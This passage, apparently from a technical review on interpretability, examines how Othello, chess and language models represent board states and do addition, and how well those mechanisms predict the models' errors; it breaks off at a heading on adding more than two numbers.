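Baldwin trained a model on games in which the players had a favorite corner and chose the legal move closest to it 80% of the time, then tested it on games without that bias. The model predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time in the biased games and 98.6% of the time in the unbiased ones. Someone who knew that the model represents the board would have correctly expected mostly legal moves in the unbiased games, but would have had no reason to expect errors to become seven times as common.

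A model that Li and colleagues trained on games between expert players did much worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time on held-out expert games, and it failed immediately when researchers replaced moves with other legal ones.

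## Where Othello and chess models depart from the board (2023 to 2026)

A model that chooses moves from an internal board should compute the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this in the eight-layer Othello model trained on random games. They compared the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's top moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the top moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common toward the end of the game.

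The same thing happened when only 90% of the squares had to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move playable. The model therefore seems able to find late moves without the full board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a crude rule about empty squares and their neighbors could often be enough.

The model still uses its board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited a square after move 30, the model averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that early layers may find candidate moves with simple rules and later layers refine them using the board. Testing which one determines the model's predictions would require positions where the rules and the board give different answers, such as positions with an empty square surrounded by discs where no capture is possible.

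### A board assembled from local rules

In 2024, researchers found evidence that the Othello model tracks the board by combining many local rules, each of which is often but not always right. It can't update the board after every move, as a person would, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. Sixty updates in a row would take about sixty layers, and the model has eight.

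The best-documented rule belongs to L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, since counting starts at 0). If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". This makes sense because the opponent has just played A4, and any discs captured along that line now belong to the opponent. D4 needs no check because it holds a disc from the start.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces this neuron through 50 games. The first version of the rule included only A4. But the neuron did not activate in six games, and in each of them B4 or C4 was empty, so the researcher added the condition that both be occupied. The revised rule fits all 50 games, but the researcher had used those same games to revise it, so this was not a test on new inputs.

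The check on B4 works through a second neuron, L0N377, which fires and blocks L1N421 unless B4 has already been played. If it has, three attention heads carry that information forward and stop L0N377 from firing.

The rule fails when A4 captures discs along some other line and B4 or C4 is still "mine". This happened in seven of the 50 games. Each time, L1N421 fired and pushed the internal board toward the wrong answer. Later layers corrected the error, though in two of the games not until layer 4. Someone who knows the rule can therefore predict a temporary error inside the model that never shows up in its moves.

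One neuron also explains only a small part of the board. In the first game the researcher studied, L1N421 supplied about 37% of the change that made C4 "theirs", and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from A4 having just been played. The rule therefore accounts for about 22% of the change.

The rule does not carry over to other parts of the board either. A5, B5, C5 and D5 form the same kind of line, and the same Othello rules apply to it, but L1N421 does nothing there. To predict how the model handles a capture from A5, a researcher would have to find the neurons responsible for that line. The Fourier formula for modular addition, by contrast, covers every pair of numbers.

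The model also uses local rules to turn the board state into legal moves. For example, *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron that activates when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", and then promotes F2 as a legal move. There are 1,036 such patterns on the board. The 2024 research found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each correspond to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns.

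### Testing the rules on new games

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

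They then used the trees to predict the effects of ablating neurons in 500 test games. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and ablated the neurons that, according to the trees, detect the first. This should lower the probability of the move when only the first pattern is present, but not when only the second is.

| Effect on the move's probability (48 squares away from the center) | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
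|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The predicted difference appeared, but its size depends on the measure. The average drop was only twice as large, while near-total losses were ten times as common. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways of recognizing it. The ablation caused very few illegal moves, because a legal move can lose much of its probability and still rank above all the illegal ones.

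More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the 70% mark. Some may follow rules too long for a decision tree with four questions, and others may not follow local rules at all. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. Singh and colleagues do not consider these circuits rule-based. The model probably combines local rules with something more general.

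### The same board after different moves

A model that tracks the board should treat the same continuations as legal after any two move orders that lead to the same board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tests this by taking two games that reached the same board and sampling 30 continuations from the model after the first. The model passes only if it also gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second game.

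The model trained on random games passed for 98% of boards, and the model trained on championship games passed for 0%. The test is harsh on the championship model, which learned to predict what experts would play. The order of moves may reflect the players' plans, so the model could give a legal move a probability below 1% for reasons unrelated to the board.

The championship model's failure after researchers replace some of its moves is harder to dismiss, because only illegal moves count as errors. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, only 66% of the model's games remained legal throughout. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games would have at least one move replaced. The model had made no illegal moves when none of its moves were replaced, so it must have made one in roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement. At a 10% chance per move, 5% of its games remained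 legal, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

Earlier tests had not revealed this difference, because probes could read the board from both models and both models usually predicted legal moves. Anyone who inferred from the probes that the championship model would cope with unusual moves would have been badly wrong.

### What the model carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. They randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small number of labeled games, and recorded the labels it gave to other games. They then repeated this with new random labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that end in the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to games that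 end in different boards.

Here are the scores for a transformer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| | Treats identical boards alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning Othello made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart and did not make it treat identical boards more alike. Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs, and in all of them the models were significantly more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal moves. Some models trained to output the whole board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

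This result is compatible with the editing experiments because the two test different things. An edit tests how a fixed model chooses moves. Further training changes the weights, and with only a few examples, the model will probably build on whatever features are most prominent in its activations. After training on move prediction, those may well be the legal moves. The result is a reason not to predict how a model will adapt to a new task from the fact that it represents the board. It is much weaker evidence about how the original model will play a new game.

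### Leading chess models into illegal moves

An opponent that looks for mistakes is a harder test than random detours. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and played legal moves against them until they made an illegal one or the game ended. Their strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

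On held-out games, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but the look-ahead opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games had a failure rate below 40%, but the test games had started from openings in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced those openings with random legal moves.

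| Opening | Look-ahead opponent forces an illegal move | Opponent playing random legal moves does |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the training data | 38–39% | 10.7% |
| 10 random moves per player | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 20 random moves per player | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 30 random moves per player | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Much of the model's apparent grasp of the rules came from staying close to familiar positions. In an adversarial detour, the opponent plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. These detours beat the other model, which was trained on random chess games, 51.6% of the time, far less often than the look-ahead opponent did. The Othello model's near-perfect record against detours is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a look-ahead opponent.

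The board account also predicts that when a model makes an illegal move, the move should be legal on the model's mistaken internal board. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess study, one opponent chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Against this opponent, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves made by the models with the most training data were legal on the board that the probe read.

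This result means that a probe on the last layer is a poor way to predict which illegal move a chess model will make. I would not conclude that chess models ignore the board, because the probes read the last layer, where the move is already largely determined. In Othello, edits had to begin in the middle layers to work well.

### How often a whole game stays legal

The 0.01% error rate for the Othello model counts only its top prediction. If the model instead picks moves at random according to its own probabilities, it will sometimes pick an unlikely illegal one, and the risk accumulates over a game. Cao and colleagues calculated this risk as

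$$1-\prod_{i\le t}(1-p_i)$$

where p_i is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves at move i. It reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is the chance of at least one illegal move so far, not the chance at move 58 alone, and it averages out to about 0.13% per move. A cumulative risk would rise even if every move were equally risky, so the 7.1% does not by itself show that the model gets worse late in the game.

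When Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 complete games, 885 were legal throughout. The 11.5% failure rate is higher than the calculated 7.1%, probably in part because the calculation drops a game once it contains an illegal move, so the games left in the average are those where illegal moves are less likely.

They also tried to detect illegal moves from the model's activations. A linear probe trained on labeled examples scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 94% of the time. A second method needs no labels and relies on activations changing less than usual from one move to the next around an illegal move. It ranked such pairs correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying it to features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, raised this to about 75%. But this method also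 uses activations from the moves after the suspicious one, so it can recognize a violation but not forecast it.

### Two sets of rules in one model

Chawla and colleagues show that a mechanism can matter a great deal on rare inputs and hardly at all on the rest. They trained one model on both standard Othello and a variant in which only the outermost captured discs change color. Many opening sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. A small circuit in the middle layers determines which game's rules the model applies.

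Ablating that circuit lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Testing only overall legality could easily have made the circuit seem unimportant. On new ambiguous openings, steering the circuit toward the variant reduced standard Othello's share of the moves legal in only one of the two games from 48% to 1%.

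A separate model, trained on both standard Othello and the variant that deletes captured discs, behaved differently. Random play in that variant almost never produces a long sequence that is also legal in standard Othello. On long sequences legal in both games, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. The model had mostly dropped the less likely board. Predicting which board a model will keep therefore requires knowing something about how often each game produces such sequences in training.

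### Which forecasts need the rules

Knowing that the Othello model trained on random games uses an internal board is enough to predict that it will allow the same moves after different routes to the same position, that it will usually keep making legal moves after an odd but legal one, and that editing a disc on that board will change its choice of moves even late in the game. These predictions don't require knowing how the model computes the board. They do need evidence that the particular model uses its board in this way, because the championship model failed the first two even though a probe could read its board.

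The board account implies which moves should follow from a wrong internal board, but not when the internal board will be wrong. The local rules give some indication of when. For example, neuron L1N421 should misfire whenever A4 captures along another line and B4 and C4 are occupied but not both "theirs". But in the games where researchers have followed this misfire, later layers corrected the error. To predict an illegal move in the intact model, researchers would have to find a position where several rules misfire together and nothing corrects them. They would need to know how hundreds of neurons combine, including those that no short rule describes.

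## How language models add small numbers, and the errors this implies (2024 to 2026)

Like the Othello model, large language models combine many simple rules when they answer a short sum such as 36 + 59. They can answer in a single pass because many have one token for each small number. GPT-J has one for every number up to 361, and Llama 3.1 has one for every number up to 999. Unlike the small networks that learned only modular addition, these models learned to add from ordinary text and still make mistakes, so researchers can check an account of the mechanism against wrong answers as well as right ones.

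### Neurons that each follow a simple rule

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic arithmetic operations in two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the output of a single component with its output on another problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

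Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to answer correctly, and most of them respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond whenever the first number is even. Each heuristic adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic, though a match only required more than 60% overlap between the problems that activate the neuron most and the problems that fit the heuristic.

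When the researchers kept the important heads and MLPs and replaced everything else with average activations, the right answer's logit kept 96% of its value relative to the top logit. This result covers only problems that the model already answered correctly, and it does not mean that the researchers could reproduce 96% of the model's answers.

The rules also imply that removing the neurons for one rule should mostly hurt accuracy on problems that fit that rule. Removing them lowered accuracy on those problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still answered most problems correctly because several unrelated rules support each answer.

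### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself and

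$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

For each period T, the numbers go around a circle, as in the Fourier algorithm for modular addition. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 100 encodes the number's approximate size. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

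To test whether GPT-J uses the representation the formula describes, researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one for the right number. The right answer's logit rose by 8.34 with the real activation, by 7.21 (86% as much) with the activation the formula predicts, and by 6.13 with one from a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. The formula still did better than that summary when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%. It can therefore predict a usable activation for a number it wasn't fitted to, though this is a prediction about the model's activations rather than its answers.

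Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then add by the clock method, which combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

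They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models, which may mean Llama uses additional methods. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the formula did worse than the statistical summary, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

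In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They approximated the activity of its MLPs with a combination of learned features, many of which respond to something a person can name, and mapped how those features influence one another on that prompt. On general text, the features reproduced the MLPs' output with an error of about 22%, so they miss part of what the model does.

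The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number that fits both results is 95.

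*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had found a similar division of labor in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic. According to *Close enough?* (2026), that work showed that MLPs approximate the size of the answer with low-frequency waves, while attention layers use high-frequency waves for modular arithmetic.

The features for pairs, such as "6 + 9", are necessary because a neuron that adds up separate signals from two numbers can't detect a particular sum. Suppose a neuron receives p(x) from the first number and q(y) from the second and is active when the total is positive. Whatever p and q are,

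$$[p(1)+q(4)]+[p(2)+q(3)]=[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]$$

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. Then at least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs.

The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the sign of individual features. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, and reversing the one for a number ending in 9 made it answer 91. Both times the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as the account predicts. The account is less useful for predicting the new digit. The 8 in 98 fits 9 + 9, but the same reasoning gives 6 + 6 in the second case, which would make the answer 92, not 91.

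A more impressive prediction involved text with no explicit sum. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that dates from about 1960, where the next token is the year, 1995. The model apparently gets the final 5 by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

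### The mistakes that should follow

In 36 + 59, the last-digit path limits the answer to numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, and the magnitude path selects among them. If the model takes the candidate closest to its magnitude estimate, any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, while 88 leads to 85 and 101 leads to 105. Poor magnitude information should therefore produce answers that are off by exactly ten. If the last-digit path fails instead, the answer should be a near miss such as 93 or 96.

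The "closest to the estimate" rule is a simplification. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 8, the rule would give 88, but Claude answered 98 in the experiment above. Other features evidently help determine the tens digit.

The helix implies the same kind of mistake. If the model scores each candidate by how well it matches the sum on each circle, and the four circles have equal weight, the scores are:

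| Candidate's distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

Numbers ten apart are in the same place on the three faster circles, and only the slowest one separates them. The strongest competitors to 95 are therefore 85 and 105, not 94 and 96. This remains true unless the slowest circle has more than 13 times the weight of each of the others. (The calculation leaves out the helix's straight-line part, which also helps to separate them.)

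### The mistakes researchers found

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. If these errors had been spread evenly over the 20 numbers closest to the right answer, only 10% would have been off by ten in either direction.

A person who forgets to carry also gets 85 for 36 + 59, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J was making that mistake. Forgetting to carry can't explain an answer of 67 to 32 + 45, because that sum has no carry. If it were the cause, answers that are ten too low should come disproportionately from sums that need a carry. They found no statistically significant sign of this. The figures imply at least 445 answers that were ten too low, enough to reveal a strong effect.

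The researchers then found that GPT-J turns the helix into logits that rise and fall with a period of ten across the possible answers, which explains why errors of ten are common. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers that are ten too low are more common than answers that are ten too high.

The researchers counted GPT-J's mistakes first and then offered two possible causes, though they could have predicted errors of ten from the clock method alone, as the table shows. The one prediction they tested, about carrying, was wrong. The helix also doesn't determine which of the 10,000 sums GPT-J will get wrong, beyond a tendency to fail on larger ones. Up to half of its wrong answers were not numbers, which an account of addition can't predict.

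Nikankin and colleagues also examined mistakes afterward, comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They hypothesized that the problems it got wrong either had too few relevant neurons or had relevant neurons that contributed too little to the right answer. The first hypothesis failed, because those problems had more relevant neurons on average. The second fit, but the difference was slight. The neurons' total support for the right answer is therefore only a weak basis for predicting a failure, and it can't be used to predict which wrong number will appear.

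Models also make carrying errors when they add longer numbers, which take several tokens to write. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes off-by-one digits in long sums to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across a threshold. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), borderline carries and misaligned digits together made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors on long additions and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

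### Sound components that faulty ones outweigh

If a model's answer is the sum of contributions from many components, it can be wrong even when some of them favor the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined this in seven models, mostly on a programming task. The models had to finish a line of Python with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. Each of the four possible answers is a single token. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses, but the GPT-2 models never got four right.

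The researchers converted each component's contribution directly into logits and checked whether the right token had a higher logit than the other three. Most components were reliable for only one of the four cases. Many raised the logits of both the right token and a wrong one, such as the tokens for four and three parentheses. But one attention head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

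Rai and colleagues concluded that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. If so, amplifying the reliable ones should fix the errors without retraining. They ranked the attention heads on training examples and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads amplified, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60, every model reached about 100% on every case except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

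The forecast came before the result, and the researchers tested it on separate examples. But for each number of parentheses, those examples differed from the training examples only in a three-digit number inside the code, which doesn't affect the answer. They were new in the sense that 25 was a new input for the remainder networks. A wider variety of code would better test whether the heads are reliable in general.

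The same method helped much less with arithmetic:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

The gains in addition were probably small partly because the researchers amplified attention heads, whereas Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both found that MLPs do most of the computation. It therefore remains plausible that models have components that add correctly but are outweighed by others, though the evidence is much weaker than for parentheses.

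Pythia-6.9B's starting accuracy of 25.4% is also far below the 77.2% that Kantamneni and Tegmark measured. They used smaller numbers and told the model to output only a number, an instruction that had significantly improved accuracy. These models' error rates depend heavily on the form of the question.

### From plain sums to months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers then convert 14 to February. The model does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't add by moving around that circle.

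This account implies that partial results should be interchangeable between tasks. The researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, expecting the answer February. Such transfers into month questions produced the predicted answer about as often as the unmodified model answers comparable questions correctly. They also worked at least 40% of the time in questions about weekdays and hours. Transfers from months into plain sums produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month.

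Copying from "six months after August" unexpectedly raised the probability of 114, which is 100 too high, as well as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it reasons about months. Someone who knew the periods they found for sums (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) could have predicted the error before the experiment. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are in the same place on every circle.

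The two-stage process also helps to explain mistakes. Llama answered 82% of month questions correctly for offsets of up to a year. Most of its errors came when the answer wrapped past December, because the sum then exceeds 12 and the conversion has to do more than look up a month. When the model answered wrongly, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. Transferring the activations from wrongly answered questions into a plain addition problem produced the right total in 63% of interventions. For twenty months after October, for example, that total is 30.

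### Symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a change of wording changes the mechanism. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the most important late-layer neurons for each format in three Llama 3 models. The lists for the three formats overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to answer in any format, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

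The format still strongly affects accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

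The researchers conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, not from the use of different neurons. The experiment is weaker evidence for a shared method than the 97% suggests, because the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer forms and the successful run used the same numbers. The transfer may therefore have copied over a finished answer. The experiment does show that the rest of the model can use these neurons' output in either format.

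For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, compared with about 5% by chance. The average over the four operations was 30.6%. Many of the other neurons matched partly, since a neuron can belong to several families. Someone who had worked out the neurons' rules from symbolic sums could therefore predict which neurons would matter in a word problem, but would often be at least partly wrong about what a given neuron responds to. The researchers did not test whether attention heads deliver the numbers in the same way in each format, and they chose the neurons using only problems that the model got right.

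### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts mostly describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 covers part of a much slower wave. The last-digit path in Claude corresponds to the fast circles of the helix, and the magnitude path corresponds to the slow circle and the straight line.

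Feucht and colleagues give the clearest evidence for this. They identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that help add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups that each compute the sum for one period. Of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, Llama was the one in which their helix for the sum explained the least.

Researchers still disagree about how regular the process is. Under the clock method, 36 + 59 and 47 + 48 produce the same helix for 95, so they should have the same runner-up answers and similar chances of error. Under the heuristics account, the two sums activate different sets of neurons, some of which fail to respond when their rule applies, so the model could get one sum wrong and the other right. Comparing a model's logits across pairs with the same total would help to decide between the two accounts,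 much as it helped to distinguish the clock method from the pizza method. Some features in Claude already support the less regular account, because they respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which the waves don't describe well.

Different models may also use different mixtures of methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that waves appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models. It also reports that networks trained from scratch on single-token addition can learn several strategies, depending on the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the clock could be one of several methods working together in a large model.

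## Carry errors predicted from how far ahead a model looks (2023 to 2026)

People add from right to left because carries move that way. A model that writes only the answer, using several tokens, works from left to right, so it needs to know whether a carry will reach the first digit before it writes that digit. That can depend on the last column. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. A model that considers only nearby columns should fail on particular sums and give particular wrong digits.

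### A one-layer network that misses long carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, reverse-engineered a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. It calculates each digit of the answer separately, just before writing it. For most digits, one head supplies the last digit of that column's sum. Another detects whether the next column to the right makes a carry or sums to exactly 9, and the remaining head detects whether the column after that makes a carry. If a and b are the digits in each column, counted from the right, the network writes

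$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where c_i is 1 if a_{i−1} + b_{i−1} is at least 10, or if it is exactly 9 and a_{i−2} + b_{i−2} is at least 10. Otherwise c_i is 0.

This works for 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9. It should fail for 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two. To compute the thousands digit, the network uses the sums of the hundreds and tens columns. Both are 9, which it treats as no carry, so it should output 0 instead of the correct 1.

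The rule should fail when a column that produces a carry by itself is followed by two columns whose digits sum to 9. In a random five-digit sum, a column produces a carry by itself with probability 0.45, and its digits sum to 9 with probability 0.1. The pattern can start in any of three columns, so the expected failure rate is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%.

Quirke and Barez sorted the questions by the kind of carry they need and found that the network had low loss when a carry crossed one nine and high loss when it crossed more. They say their analysis predicted this failure and an experiment confirmed it. However, they tracked the loss on these questions during training, so it is hard to tell how much they predicted before seeing the results. A second network, with different starting weights, a different optimizer and a slightly different answer format, had the same weakness.

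The network's exact wrong answer is less certain. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that it answers 0901 to 555 + 446, whereas the rule above gives 0001. To get 0901, the network would have to ignore every carry that starts more than one column away from the digit it is computing, and it would then fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums. The paper reports that the network is 99% accurate, which fits the rule above much better.

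Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 new networks, mostly with two or three layers, on data with extra long carries. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The accurate networks can handle 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, where the carry passes through eight columns that each sum to 9. They treat such a column as undecided and use the columns to its right to settle whether it carries. In one five-digit network, the researchers had matched 48 components to this procedure. When they ablated the other 104, the network kept 94% of its accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it lost all of it.

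The 2023 prediction would have been wrong for these networks. The one-layer network had also seen extra long carries in training, so the additional layers probably matter as well as the data.

### Looking one digit ahead

Language models that learned to add from ordinary text have a similar weakness. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. Probes trained on the models' activations just before the first digit of a three-digit answer predicted that digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The paper proposed that the models look only one column ahead to determine whether to carry.

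In 147 + 255, the hundreds sum to 3 and the tens sum to 9, so the first digit is 4 if the units carry and 3 if they don't. The units sum to 12, so the answer is 402. A model that ignores the units when writing the first digit can't distinguish this problem from 142 + 255, which is 397. If it leaves out the carry, it writes 3. When it reaches the tens, the units are only one column away, so it should get the last two digits right and answer 302.

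Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten sum to 9. If the model guesses at random in those cases, it should get the first digit right 95% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Baeumel and colleagues predicted 97.4% because they treated the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Gemma got 97.1% right and Mistral 94.6%.

Accuracies this high fit many accounts. A better test used five new sets of 100 problems that differed in where the carries fell:

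| Tens column | Units make a carry | Mistral, first digit right | Gemma, first digit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums to less than 9 | No | 100% | 100% |
| Sums to less than 9 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Sums to more than 9 | No | 100% | 99% |
| Sums to 9 | Yes | 77% | 81% |
| Sums to 9 | No | 71% | 86% |

Almost all the errors came from problems whose tens digits sum to 9, as the one-digit rule implies. No one could have picked out those problems from the models' accuracy of about 95% alone.

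The same figures show that the rule is not strictly true. A model that ignored the units would write a carry equally often in the last two rows, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%. Both models must therefore use some information about the units, which is consistent with the probes' accuracy being slightly above chance. The close match between 97.4% and the measured accuracies is partly luck, because the models do better than a coin flip on ambiguous columns, but those columns are more common than predicted.

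Tokenization changes which sums a model is likely to get wrong. Llama-3-8B writes three digits as a single token, and it got at least 99% of the first digits right in all five sets, so 147 + 255 is not hard for it. It has to write two tokens for six-digit numbers, and its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when the hundreds digits summed to 9 and the tens digits produced a carry, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

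### Adding more than two numbers

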